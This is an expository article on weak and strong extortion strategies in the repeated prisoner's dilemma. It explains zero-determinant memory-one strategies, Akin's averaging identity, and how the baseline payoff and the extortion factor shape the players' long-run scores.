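# Weak and strong extortion strategies in repeated games

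## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and its long-run payoffs

An extortion strategy in a repeated game links the two players' long-run scores so that whenever the opponent's score rises, the extortioner's rises by more. The opponent cannot break this link, whatever they play. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist. This was surprising because researchers had studied the game for some sixty years and generally assumed that no simple strategy could enforce an unfair split.

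Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014) introduced the terms "weak extortion" and "strong extortion" in *Extortion under Uncertainty*, a study of games in which players sometimes misread each other's moves. When the players' payoffs improve, a weak extortioner gains more than the opponent. A strong extortioner also never ends up with the lower score. Both definitions are based on long-run payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

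### One round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players, X and Y, each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and neither sees the other's choice in advance. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector takes the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The usual numbers are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which give this table, with X's payoff first:

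| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| X defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S, which makes defection the better choice whatever the other player does. With the usual values, it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players can reason this way, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. The payoffs must also satisfy 2R > T + S. Otherwise, two players who took turns exploiting each other would do at least as well as two who always cooperated. With these values, taking turns earns each player 2.5 per round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

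Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, stresses that these payoffs measure how much a player wants an outcome, all consequences considered. If X would feel guilty after exploiting Y, or would fear Y's friends, then T is lower for X, and the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. The model assumes only that Y prefers a higher payoff, and includes none of the menace or resentment that the word "extortion" suggests.

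### Many rounds

Now suppose X and Y play the same game repeatedly, each knowing everything that happened before, so that either can punish a defection in later rounds. If both know which round is the last, this threat no longer deters defection. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect there. Since they will defect in the final round whatever happens in the one before, they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. Theorists therefore study games with no known last round, and in the simplest version the game never ends.

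The long-run payoffs of players X and Y, written s_X and s_Y, are the limits of their average payoffs over the first N rounds as N grows. The payoff from any single round doesn't affect these limits. For example, when X plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move, and Y always defects, X scores 0 in the first round and Y scores 5. Both score 1 in every later round. After 200 rounds the averages are 0.995 for X and 1.02 for Y, and both converge to 1.

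The average payoffs don't always settle, though. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, gives an example in which X plays tit-for-tat and Y alternates between stretches of cooperation and defection, each three times as long as the last. With the usual payoffs, both players' running averages keep swinging between about 2.5 and 1.5. Ueda proved that when X uses a payoff-controlling strategy, the total deviation from the relation X imposes stays below a fixed bound however long the game lasts, so the average deviation per round tends to zero even if the payoff averages never settle.

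Actual matches end. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and tit-for-tat won both. For the second, Axelrod drew match lengths from a distribution with a 0.346% chance of ending after each move, so the median length was about 200 moves. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving Fortran programs and replayed that tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays. They also found that the original field of 63 entries especially favoured tit-for-tat, so its victory is weaker evidence of general merit than its fame suggests.

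Tit-for-tat won these tournaments on total points, although it can never outscore its opponent in a single match. It defects only in the round after the opponent defects, so at best it ties. Its total is high because its matches tend to go well for both players. Scoring many points is a different aim from outscoring the opponent. Strong extortion, unlike weak extortion, guarantees that X never scores less than the opponent.

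### Strategies as four probabilities

A strategy can use the whole history of play, but Press and Dyson had X use only the previous round, and much of the later work on extortion does the same. Such a memory-one strategy is a list of four probabilities of cooperating, (p1, p2, p3, p4), one for each outcome of the previous round in the order CC, CD, DC, DD. X's own move comes first, so p2 is the probability that X cooperates after a round in which X cooperated and Y defected. Y's list puts Y's own move first, so a round that is CD for X is DC for Y.

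Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, tested extortioners against four standard memory-one strategies:

| Strategy | (p1, p2, p3, p4) | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always-cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Cooperate regardless |
| Always-defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Defect regardless |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Copy the opponent's last move |
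| Win-stay lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Repeat a move that earned R or T, change one that earned S or P |

Win-stay lose-shift cooperates after mutual defection, because a payoff of 1 counts as a loss and the strategy switches moves after a loss. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), who called it Pavlov, reported its success in evolutionary simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*.

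The four probabilities don't specify the opening move, which can affect the long-run payoffs. If two tit-for-tat players both open with cooperation, they cooperate forever and earn 3 each. If both open with defection, they earn 1 each. If one opens with cooperation and the other with defection, they alternate between CD and DC and average 2.5 each. Akin explains that the long-run averages don't depend on the opening moves when all of X's and Y's probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

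Press and Dyson proved that if X's moves depend only on the previous round, Y gains nothing by remembering more. X doesn't respond to older history, so Y's use of it affects X only as randomness. Averaging Y's behaviour over that history gives a memory-one strategy that produces the same two scores against this X. It is therefore enough to check memory-one opponents to find which scores are possible against a given memory-one X. The replacement depends on X's strategy, so the theorem does not make long memory useless in general. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) studies players who both remember several rounds.

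### The possible pairs of payoffs

With s_X on the horizontal axis and s_Y on the vertical, every round lands on (3, 3), (0, 5), (5, 0) or (1, 1). A long-run result is the mean of these points weighted by the share of rounds that end in each outcome, so the possible pairs fill a quadrilateral with corners (R, R), (S, T), (T, S) and (P, P). It is long and fairly thin, with (R, R) slightly above the line from (S, T) to (T, S) and (P, P) well below it. Akin (2016), in *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that the figure has four corners only if 2P < T + S. If P were 2.6, two constant defectors would do better than two players who take turns defecting, and (P, P) would fall inside a triangle.

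On the diagonal the players earn the same; above it Y is ahead, below it X is. The size of the lead depends on only two of the four outcomes:

s_Y − s_X = (share of CD − share of DC) × (T − S)

Rounds of mutual cooperation and mutual defection raise or lower both scores together and leave the gap alone.

Conventional theory does little to predict where in the quadrilateral the players will end up. In *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, Roemheld (2013) applies the folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games, which makes any point that gives both players more than P an equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue. One player's choice of strategy can narrow the range much further. If X always defects, only the segment from (1, 1) to (5, 0) remains. If X always cooperates, only the segment from (3, 3) to (0, 5) remains. Along both segments, one player's payoff rises as the other's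 falls. If X plays tit-for-tat, only the diagonal from (1, 1) to (3, 3) remains. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) gives tit-for-tat as an example of a strategy that lets a player control how the two payoffs relate.

Most memory-one strategies restrict the players' payoffs less than tit-for-tat does. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) plotted the payoffs of win-stay lose-shift against randomly chosen opponents, and the points spread over a polygon. When an extortioner faced random opponents, the points fell on a single line. This line slopes upward less steeply than tit-for-tat's, so any increase in Y's payoff comes with a larger increase in X's.

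### What a player can secure alone

The maximin payoff is the highest payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma it equals P. X can guarantee P by always defecting, which earns 5 or 1 in each round. X cannot guarantee more, because if Y always defects, X earns either 0 or 1 in each round.

Some respectable strategies average less than the mutual-defection payoff of 1 against a constant defector. Always-cooperate earns 0. Win-stay lose-shift tries cooperation again after each mutual defection, so its payoff alternates between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5, while the defector averages 3. Tit-for-tat averages 1 in the long run.

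A player can earn more than the maximin payoff and still earn less than the opponent. At the point (2, 3), X earns twice the maximin payoff but trails Y by one point per round. Whether X can rule out such points depends on where X's line crosses the diagonal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extortioners that Press and Dyson described have lines that start at (P, P), so their gains are measured from the maximin payoff. P is both the mutual-defection payoff and the maximin payoff in this game, but the two payoffs differ in the game of chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players.

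### A worked example

Press and Dyson give the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) as an illustration. X cooperates with probability 11/13 (about 85%) after mutual cooperation, 7/26 (about 27%) after exploiting Y, and 0 after mutual defection.

Let Y always cooperate. Then only CC and DC can occur, and the long-run payoffs depend on how often each does. Write v for the share of rounds that end in CC. X cooperates in the next round with probability 11/13 after CC and 7/26 after DC, and in the long run the share of CC rounds must reproduce itself:

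v = (11/13) v + (7/26)(1 − v)

Multiplying by 26 and collecting terms gives 11v = 7. So 7 rounds in 11 end in mutual cooperation, and X exploits Y in the other 4. X's average is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, about 3.73, and Y's is (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11, about 1.91. X earns more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, while Y earns less than 3 but more than the 1 that constant defection would bring.

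The same calculation works for other opponents. If Y chooses each move by tossing a fair coin, all four outcomes occur, and X cooperates in 7 out of 24 rounds in the long run. If Y always defects, play soon reaches mutual defection and stays there, since p4 is 0.

| Y's behaviour | CC | CD | DC | DD | s_X | s_Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | 7/11 | 0 | 4/11 | 0 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
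| Tosses a fair coin | 7/48 | 7/48 | 17/48 | 17/48 | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each player's surplus is their score minus the maximin payoff of 1. When Y always cooperates, X's surplus is 2.73 and Y's is 0.91. When Y tosses a coin, the surpluses are 1.56 and 0.52, and when Y always defects, both are zero. In each case X's surplus is three times Y's.

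## How one player can force a linear relation between the payoffs

In the last example, X's surplus was three times Y's against all three opponents, and the ratio would have been the same against any other opponent. This is because, in a long game, X must switch from cooperation to defection about as often as it switches back, and X can choose the four probabilities so that this balance forces a linear relation between the two payoffs.

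### The averaging argument

Akin gives a proof that takes only a few lines, and credits it to the 2012 paper by Hilbe and colleagues. Let v1(n), v2(n), v3(n) and v4(n) be the chances that round n ends in CC, CD, DC and DD. X cooperates in the first two outcomes, so X's chance of cooperating in round n is v1(n) + v2(n). By the definition of a memory-one strategy, X's chance of cooperating in round n + 1 is p1 v1(n) + p2 v2(n) + p3 v3(n) + p4 v4(n). Subtracting the first from the second gives the change from one round to the next:

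(p1 − 1) v1(n) + (p2 − 1) v2(n) + p3 v3(n) + p4 v4(n)

Now add up these changes over the first N rounds. The intermediate rounds cancel, which leaves X's chance of cooperating in round N + 1 minus the chance in round 1. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so the total is never larger than 1 in size, however long the game lasts. Dividing by N and letting N grow sends it to zero. The long-run shares of the four outcomes, v1 to v4, therefore satisfy

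(p1 − 1) v1 + (p2 − 1) v2 + p3 v3 + p4 v4 = 0

Some later papers call this identity Akin's lemma, although Akin credited others for it. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015) extends it to games with any set of possible moves, using essentially the same proof.

The identity holds because X must switch back to cooperation between any two switches to defection, so in the long run the two kinds of switch are equally frequent. X switches to defection with probability 1 − p1 after CC and 1 − p2 after CD, and back to cooperation with probability p3 after DC and p4 after DD. In the example from the last section, when Y always cooperates, 7/11 of rounds end in CC and 4/11 in DC. X therefore switches to defection in 2/13 × 7/11 = 14/143 of rounds and back to cooperation in 7/26 × 4/11 = 14/143.

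Every memory-one strategy restricts the outcomes in this way, except one. A table in *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020) works out the identity for the strategies that never randomise. These are some of them:

| Strategy | (p1, p2, p3, p4) | What the identity requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always-cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | v3 + v4 = 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | v2 = v3 |
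| Win-stay lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | v2 = v4 |
| Grim trigger | (1, 0, 0, 0) | v2 = 0 |
| Repeat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | Nothing |

Grim trigger defects forever after the first defection, so Y can exploit it at most once. Repeat never switches from its opening move, so the identity reduces to 0 = 0.

### From outcomes to payoffs

The identity concerns how often each outcome occurs. To make it concern payoffs, X picks three constants α, β and γ and looks for probabilities that satisfy four equations, one for each outcome:

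- CC: p1 − 1 = αR + βR + γ
- CD: p2 − 1 = αS + βT + γ
- DC: p3 = αT + βS + γ
- DD: p4 = αP + βP + γ

On the right of each equation, α multiplies X's payoff in that outcome and β multiplies Y's. Multiply the four equations by v1, v2, v3 and v4 and add them. The left side is the identity, so it equals zero. On the right, the payoffs weighted by their shares add up to the long-run averages. The result is

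α s_X + β s_Y + γ = 0

X can force a linear relation between the payoffs by choosing cooperation probabilities p1 to p4 that satisfy four equations. The equations have only three free constants, so most memory-one strategies don't satisfy them. With the usual payoffs, a strategy does so only if 2(1 − p2) + p4 = 3(1 − p1) + 2p3. Tit-for-tat meets this condition, with 2 on both sides, but win-stay lose-shift doesn't, with 3 on the left and 0 on the right.

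Akin shows what happens to strategies that fail. Any memory-one strategy satisfies a relation of this kind with one more term, a constant times v2 + v3, the share of rounds in which exactly one player defects. For win-stay lose-shift the relation works out as

3 s_X + 7 s_Y = 30 − 15 (v2 + v3)

Y can raise or lower v2 + v3, so the payoff pairs do not all lie on one line. This is why the payoffs Hilbe and colleagues plotted for win-stay lose-shift in 2013 spread over a polygon. A zero-determinant strategy is one for which the extra term is zero.

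### Press and Dyson's determinant

Press and Dyson derived the same relation differently, and these strategies take their name from that derivation. They assumed that both players use memory-one strategies, so the chances of the four outcomes in one round depend only on the outcome of the round before. These chances form a 4 × 4 matrix, and the long-run shares of the outcomes are the distribution that the matrix leaves unchanged.

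Press and Dyson wrote averages over this distribution in terms of determinants. A determinant is a number computed from a square array, and it is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. In Press and Dyson's determinant, X alone controls the column (p1 − 1, p2 − 1, p3, p4). Another column depends only on Y's strategy, and the last holds the quantity to average. Dividing this determinant by the same one with 1s in the last column gives the average.

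We find the average of α times X's payoff plus β times Y's payoff plus γ by putting that combination in the last column. If X's probabilities satisfy the four equations above, X's column is identical to the last one, so the determinant and the average are both zero whatever Y's column contains. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012) describes the mathematics as undergraduate linear algebra.

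The averaging argument works even when the long-run payoffs depend on the opening moves, a case where the determinant formula reduces to 0/0. For example, when two tit-for-tat players meet, the identity still gives v2 = v3, so their payoffs are equal however they open.

### Why memory and changing tactics don't help Y

The averaging argument relies on the facts that X's chance of cooperating next depends only on how the current round ended, and that a chance lies between 0 and 1. Y's behaviour matters only through the shares of the four outcomes. Y can change these shares by remembering every round or choosing a new strategy at every move, but they will still satisfy the identity. This would be true even if Y saw X's move before choosing. To violate the identity, Y would need to know in advance how X's randomising will turn out in the next round.

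Press and Dyson's derivation assumed that play had settled into its long-run pattern, so they had to check separately whether Y could evade the relation by changing strategy too fast for play to settle. Y can't, because after each outcome of a round, the chances of what comes next depend linearly on just one of Y's four probabilities. Y's constant changes therefore have the same long-run effect as a fixed strategy that uses the average of each probability.

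Y's choices can change both players' average payoffs, but the payoffs stay on the line set by X's strategy. Suppose that Y alternates between long blocks of cooperation and equally long blocks of defection against the example strategy. X averages about 3.73 in the cooperation blocks and 1 in the defection blocks, or 2.36 overall. Y averages 1.91 and 1, or 1.45 overall. X's surplus over 1 is 1.36 and Y's is 0.45, still a ratio of three to one.

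The guarantee depends on X keeping to the strategy. X may want to change it in response to Y, but Y's behaviour becomes clear only over many rounds, so Press and Dyson argue that X should change it slowly.

X doesn't need a long memory either. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* shows this for games that may end after any round. If any strategy can force a given relation, so can one that uses only Y's last move and the probability with which X cooperated in that round. A memory-one strategy is slightly different, because it uses X's actual move instead of that probability. Similarly, *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* shows that if X reacts only to Y's last few moves, Y has a best reply that considers only those same moves.

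### The four probabilities

The extortion relation is s_X − l = χ(s_Y − l), where l is the baseline payoff and χ the extortion factor. To force it, X takes the payoffs in each outcome, computes (X's payoff − l) − χ(Y's payoff − l), and multiplies by a positive number φ. This gives the left sides of the four equations, and solving them gives

- p1 = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − l)
- p2 = 1 − φ[χ(T − l) + (l − S)]
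- p3 = φ[(T − l) + χ(l − S)]
- p4 = φ(χ − 1)(l − P)

All four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. When χ is above 1, l can be at most R because p1 can't exceed 1, and l must be at least P because p4 can't be negative.

The strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) comes from these formulas with l = 1, χ = 3 and φ = 1/26:

| Outcome | X's payoff − 1 | Y's payoff − 1 | First minus 3 × second | Divided by 26 | Probability |
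| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | p1 = 1 − 2/13 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | p2 = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | p3 = 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p4 = 0 |

The fourth column shows how far each outcome moves X from the target of three times Y's surplus. Mutual cooperation leaves X 4 points short, because both players gain the same amount. Being exploited leaves X 13 points short, and exploiting Y puts X 7 points ahead. X falls behind the target only in rounds where X cooperates, and the further behind X falls, the more likely X is to defect next. After exploiting Y, X sometimes returns to cooperation. Over a long game, the shortfalls and excesses cancel.

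### The scale φ

The number φ does not appear in the relation between the payoffs. It multiplies all of X's switching probabilities equally, so halving φ halves each probability and leaves their ratios unchanged.

Since p2 can't be negative, φ can be at most 1/[χ(T − l) + (l − S)]. Since p3 can't exceed 1, φ can also be at most 1/[(T − l) + χ(l − S)]. The first limit is lower when l is below the midpoint of T and S, which is 2.5 with the usual payoffs, and the second is lower when l is above it. With l = 1, φ can be at most 1/(4χ + 1), or 1/13 for χ = 3. Press and Dyson set φ to half this limit.

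At the largest allowed value of φ, 1/13, the strategy is (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0). Akin describes smaller values as mixtures of this strategy with Repeat, in which X repeats its own last move. With φ = 1/26, X in effect tosses a fair coin each round, following the first strategy on heads and Repeat on tails. At φ = 0, X always plays Repeat and enforces no linear relation between the payoffs.

φ keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1, and it also affects how quickly the payoffs approach the long-run relation. Hao and colleagues write that the first is its only use, which is true of the long-run relation itself. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* calls φ the convergence factor because of its effect on speed. Ueda proved a bound that measures this effect. The expected total of (X's payoff − l) − χ(Y's payoff − l) over all rounds so far always lies between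 −1/φ and 1/φ, because φ times that total is the change in X's chance of cooperating.

| φ (with l = 1, χ = 3) | (p1, p2, p3, p4) | Largest total deviation | Per round after 200 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/13 | (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) | 13 | 0.065 |
| 1/26 | (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | 26 | 0.13 |
| 1/130 | (63/65, 9/10, 7/130, 0) | 130 | 0.65 |

The deviation can reach this bound. Suppose X cooperates in the first round and Y always defects. With φ = 1/26, X cooperates again with probability 1/2 after each round in which Y exploits it, so Y exploits X twice on average before X defects for good. Each of those rounds leaves X 13 points short of what the linear relation requires, so the expected total deviation is 26 points. With φ = 1/130, Y exploits X ten times on average.

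Ueda calls strategies with a smaller bound more powerful, which favours a large φ. But Press and Dyson warn that play is more likely to get stuck in endless cycles when φ is at an extreme. For example, tit-for-tat is the case χ = 1 with φ at its limit of 1/5, and two tit-for-tat players who start with different moves get stuck in such a cycle.

### Why X cannot fix X's own payoff

No strategy, however long its memory, lets X fix its own average payoff s_X. If Y always cooperates, X earns R or T in every round and averages at least R. If Y always defects, X earns S or P and averages at most P. Since R is greater than P, s_X cannot be the same against both opponents.

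The four equations lead to the same conclusion. Fixing s_X means setting β to zero, so that Y's payoff drops out. The left sides for CC and CD, p1 − 1 and p2 − 1, can't be positive, and those for DC and DD, p3 and p4, can't be negative. The CC and DD equations therefore imply that αR + γ can't exceed αP + γ, so α can't be positive. The CD and DC equations imply that αS + γ can't exceed αT + γ, so α can't be negative. Therefore α = 0, which forces γ = 0, and the strategy is Repeat.

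Y's payoff is different, because Y earns R or T when X cooperates and only S or P when X defects. X can therefore raise Y's payoff by cooperating and lower it by defecting, and can hold it at any value from P to R.

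## The baseline payoff and the extortion factor

X chooses two numbers in the relation s_X − l = χ(s_Y − l). The baseline payoff l is the payoff at which the two players' averages are equal. The extortion factor χ is the number of points X's average changes for each one-point change in Y's. In the strategy worked out so far, l was 1 and χ was 3.

The word "extortion" draws attention to the factor, which fixes how unequally the players share a gain. Who finishes ahead, though, depends on the baseline. The gap between the players equals (s_X − l) − (s_Y − l), and X's strategy makes the first bracket χ times the second, so

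s_X − s_Y = (χ − 1)(s_Y − l)

When χ is above 1, X is ahead exactly when Y earns more than l. They tie if Y earns l, and X is behind if Y earns less. Raising χ further changes only the size of the gap. Suppose l = 2 and χ = 3. If Y earns 2.2, X earns 2.6 and leads by 0.4, and if Y earns 1.8, X earns 1.4 and trails by 0.4. With χ = 5 and the same payoffs for Y, both gaps double to 0.8.

On a graph with s_X on the horizontal axis and s_Y on the vertical, X's line crosses the diagonal at the point (l, l) and has slope 1/χ. Changing the baseline l moves the crossing point along the diagonal, while changing the factor χ rotates the line around that point, from nearly diagonal when χ is just above 1 to nearly horizontal when χ is very large.

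### Which baselines X can force

X can force only baselines in the range P ≤ l ≤ R, which is 1 to 3 with the usual payoffs, as the formulas for p1 and p4 showed. X can force any baseline in that range, however large χ is, because a small enough φ keeps all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

The next table shows what goes wrong in play outside the range. For χ = 3, it lists X's surplus over l minus three times Y's surplus for each outcome. A negative number means X falls short of the target in that round.

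| l | CC | CD | DC | DD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −5 | −14 | 6 | −1 |
| 1 | −4 | −13 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −11 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −9 | 11 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 1 | −8 | 12 | 5 |

X normally makes up a shortfall by defecting. With l = 0.5, however, a round of mutual defection leaves X one point short, and cooperating against a defector would leave X 14 points short. If Y always defects, X can never catch up. With l = 3.5, if Y always cooperates, X gets ahead of the target in every round, even when X cooperates.

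*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* gives a general test for this. X can force a relation if and only if X has one way of playing a single round that never falls short of the target and one that never exceeds it, whatever Y does. For the baselines from 1 to 3 in the table, defecting never falls short of the target and cooperating never exceeds it.

More memory wouldn't help X either. If Y always defects, X earns at most P and Y earns at least P, whatever X does. If l were below P, Y would earn more than l, so X would have to earn more than Y. That is impossible against a constant defector, so no strategy can force such a baseline. A baseline above R is also impossible, because X would have to score less than a constant cooperator, which no strategy can do.

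The two ends of the range are easy to recognise in a strategy. At l = P, p4 is 0, so X never cooperates after mutual defection. At l = R, p1 is 1, so X never defects after mutual cooperation. In between, the baseline is a weighted average of P and R:

l = [(1 − p1)P + p4 R] / [(1 − p1) + p4]

For the strategy (12/13, 15/26, 9/26, 1/13), both 1 − p1 and p4 are 1/13, so l is halfway between 1 and 3.

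The limits on p1 and p4 also rule out a factor between 0 and 1, with which Y would gain more than X from every improvement. Both formulas contain χ − 1, which would then be negative, so l would have to be at least R and at most P. This is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma, where R is greater than P, so X can't be generous by choosing a small factor. A generous strategy also has χ above 1, and it favours Y only because its baseline is R and Y never earns more than R against it.

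### One factor, three baselines

Raising l by 1 adds φ(χ − 1) to X's probability of cooperating after each of the four outcomes. With χ = 3 and φ = 1/26, the increase is 1/13. This table gives the payoffs against four opponents, with X's first.

| l | X's strategy | Y always cooperates | Y tosses a fair coin | Y plays tit-for-tat | Y always defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.56, 1.52 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
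| 2 | (12/13, 15/26, 9/26, 1/13) | 3.36, 2.45 | 2.31, 2.10 | 2, 2 | 0.85, 1.62 |
| 3 | (1, 17/26, 11/26, 2/13) | 3, 3 | 2.06, 2.69 | 3, 3 | 0.69, 2.23 |

The always-cooperate column needs only the balance between X's switches. With l = 2, X switches to defection with probability 2/26 after CC and back to cooperation with probability 9/26 after DC. These balance when CC makes up 9/11 of rounds and DC 2/11. X then averages (9 × 3 + 2 × 5)/11 = 37/11 and Y averages (9 × 3)/11 = 27/11. Hao and colleagues give general formulas for this case, with Δ for the distance l − P:

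- s_X = [2 + 13χ − 2(χ − 1)Δ] / (2 + 3χ)
- s_Y = [12 + 3χ + 3(χ − 1)Δ] / (2 + 3χ)

With χ = 3, distances of 0, 1 and 2 give the three pairs in the column.

If Y always defects, the only outcomes are CD and DD. With l = 2, X switches to defection with probability 11/26 after CD and to cooperation with probability 2/26 after DD, so Y exploits X in 2 rounds out of 13. X averages 11/13 and Y averages (2 × 5 + 11 × 1)/13 = 21/13. With l = 3, Y exploits X in 4 rounds out of 13, so X averages 9/13 and Y averages 29/13.

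The ratio of surpluses is three in every cell where the players' payoffs differ from l, but whether X outscores its opponent depends on l. With l = 1, X's surplus is never negative, so X ties or wins against all four opponents. With l = 2, X beats the cooperator and the coin-tosser but loses to the defector. In that loss, X finishes 1.15 below the baseline and Y finishes 0.38 below it, again a ratio of three to one. With l = 3, X doesn't beat anyone in the table.

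Raising the baseline l lowers X's score against the cooperator, the coin-tosser and the defector, but raises it against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat forces equal payoffs, and the only point on X's line with equal payoffs is (l, l), so both players earn exactly l. Whether X gains by raising the baseline therefore depends on how many opponents reciprocate.

### One baseline, several factors

Now fix the baseline at 2 and vary the factor.

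| χ | Y always cooperates | X's lead | Y always defects | Y's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.25, 2.63 | 0.63 | 0.89, 1.44 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.36, 2.45 | 0.91 | 0.85, 1.62 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 3.56, 2.16 | 1.41 | 0.78, 1.88 | 1.10 |
| Limit of very large χ | 3.67, 2 | 1.67 | 0.75, 2 | 1.25 |

When l is above P, a larger factor widens both X's lead over a cooperator and Y's lead over X when Y defects.

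A larger extortion factor also weakens Y's incentive to cooperate. With χ = 2, switching from constant defection to constant cooperation raises Y's payoff by 1.18. With χ = 10, the same switch raises Y's payoff by only 0.28 and X's by 2.78. When χ is very large, Y has little reason to cooperate because X takes nearly all of the gain.

In the limit, Y's payoff is fixed at the baseline and X's strategy is an equalizer. X can therefore fix Y's payoff anywhere in the baseline's range, from P to R. Ueda gives an example with the usual payoffs, in which the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) fixes Y's payoff at 2. Ueda simulated this strategy against an opponent who moved at random and averaged a million runs. The total deviation of Y's payoff from 2 stayed within the bound Ueda had proved, 3 points for this strategy.

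When χ = 1, as in tit-for-tat, the relation s_X − l = s_Y − l reduces to s_X = s_Y, so it does not determine a baseline payoff l.

### When both players force a relation

Suppose Y also uses a strategy of this kind, with its own baseline. If X is ahead, Y must earn more than X's baseline. Since Y is behind, X must earn less than Y's baseline. So X's baseline is below both payoffs and Y's is above both, and the player with the smaller baseline always finishes ahead. Roemheld makes this point and concludes that when baselines have a lower bound, it is rational to expect both players to choose the same one.

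When two players' strategies have the same baseline l, neither player can be ahead, so both earn l. Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2013 that this holds whatever the two extortion factors are. A strategy's baseline is therefore also the payoff it earns against a copy of itself. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, which reports an experiment, explains l in this way.

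Roemheld's conclusion depends on players wanting to beat each other. Take χ = 3 for both. If both choose l = 3, each earns 3. If X then drops to l = 1 while Y stays at 3, the two relations are

- s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1)
- s_Y − 3 = 3(s_X − 3)

Their solution is s_X = 2.5 and s_Y = 1.5. X now wins the match but earns half a point less per round than before, so a player who cared only about points would not undercut Y here.

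### Extortion ability as a matter of degree

The identity also gives a way to measure how often X wins. Hao and colleagues distinguish strong extortion, whose baseline l is exactly P, from weak extortion, whose baseline may be above P. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) instead treat the ability to extort as a continuous quantity, defined as the chance of getting a better payoff than an opponent, and study how it changes as the baseline rises. They do this partly because a player who aims for l = P may end up slightly above it through mistakes in action or thought.

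Their test fixed χ at 2. X drew φ at random from its allowed range, and Y drew each of four cooperation probabilities at random between 0 and 1. Chen and Fu then computed the probability that s_X exceeds s_Y for baselines from P to R, in two versions of the prisoner's dilemma:

| | T | R | P | S | What happens as l rises from P to R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual payoffs | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | The chance of winning falls slowly at first, then quickly |
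| Harsher game | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | The chance of winning falls quickly at first, then slowly |

With the usual payoffs, X always outscores the opponent at l = P, does so most of the time at intermediate baselines, and never does at l = R. In the harsher game, where T + S is less than 2P, X sometimes loses even at l = P. In both games, X is still most likely to win at l = P.

An opponent who chooses each move by coin toss helps to explain the difference between the curves. X outscores this opponent only by cooperating in fewer than half of the rounds. If X cooperates in exactly half, all four outcomes are equally common and each player earns the mean of the four payoffs. X wins when l is below this mean and loses when l is above it, whatever χ and φ are. With the usual payoffs the mean is 2.25, so X can raise the baseline past the midpoint of its range and still win. In the harsher game the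 mean is 0, which equals P, so X ties at the lowest baseline and loses at every other.

The coin-tosser is at the centre of the population that Chen and Fu sampled, because each of Y's probabilities averages one half. It is only one opponent, so it accounts for the general shape of the curves but not their exact values.

A strategy's extortion ability depends heavily on that population, and randomly drawn strategies needn't resemble the ones that people or programs use. X would win every match at any baseline below R if every opponent always cooperated, whereas it would never win, and would lose every match with a baseline above P, if every opponent always defected. The measure also ignores the size of each win. With a factor of 1.01, X's leads would be too small to matter but would still count as wins.

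So the measure can't replace the distinction between l = P and l above P. With the usual payoffs, no opponent can outscore X at l = P. At l = 1.1, X would outscore almost any randomly drawn opponent but would lose to a constant defector.

### The same relation in other notations

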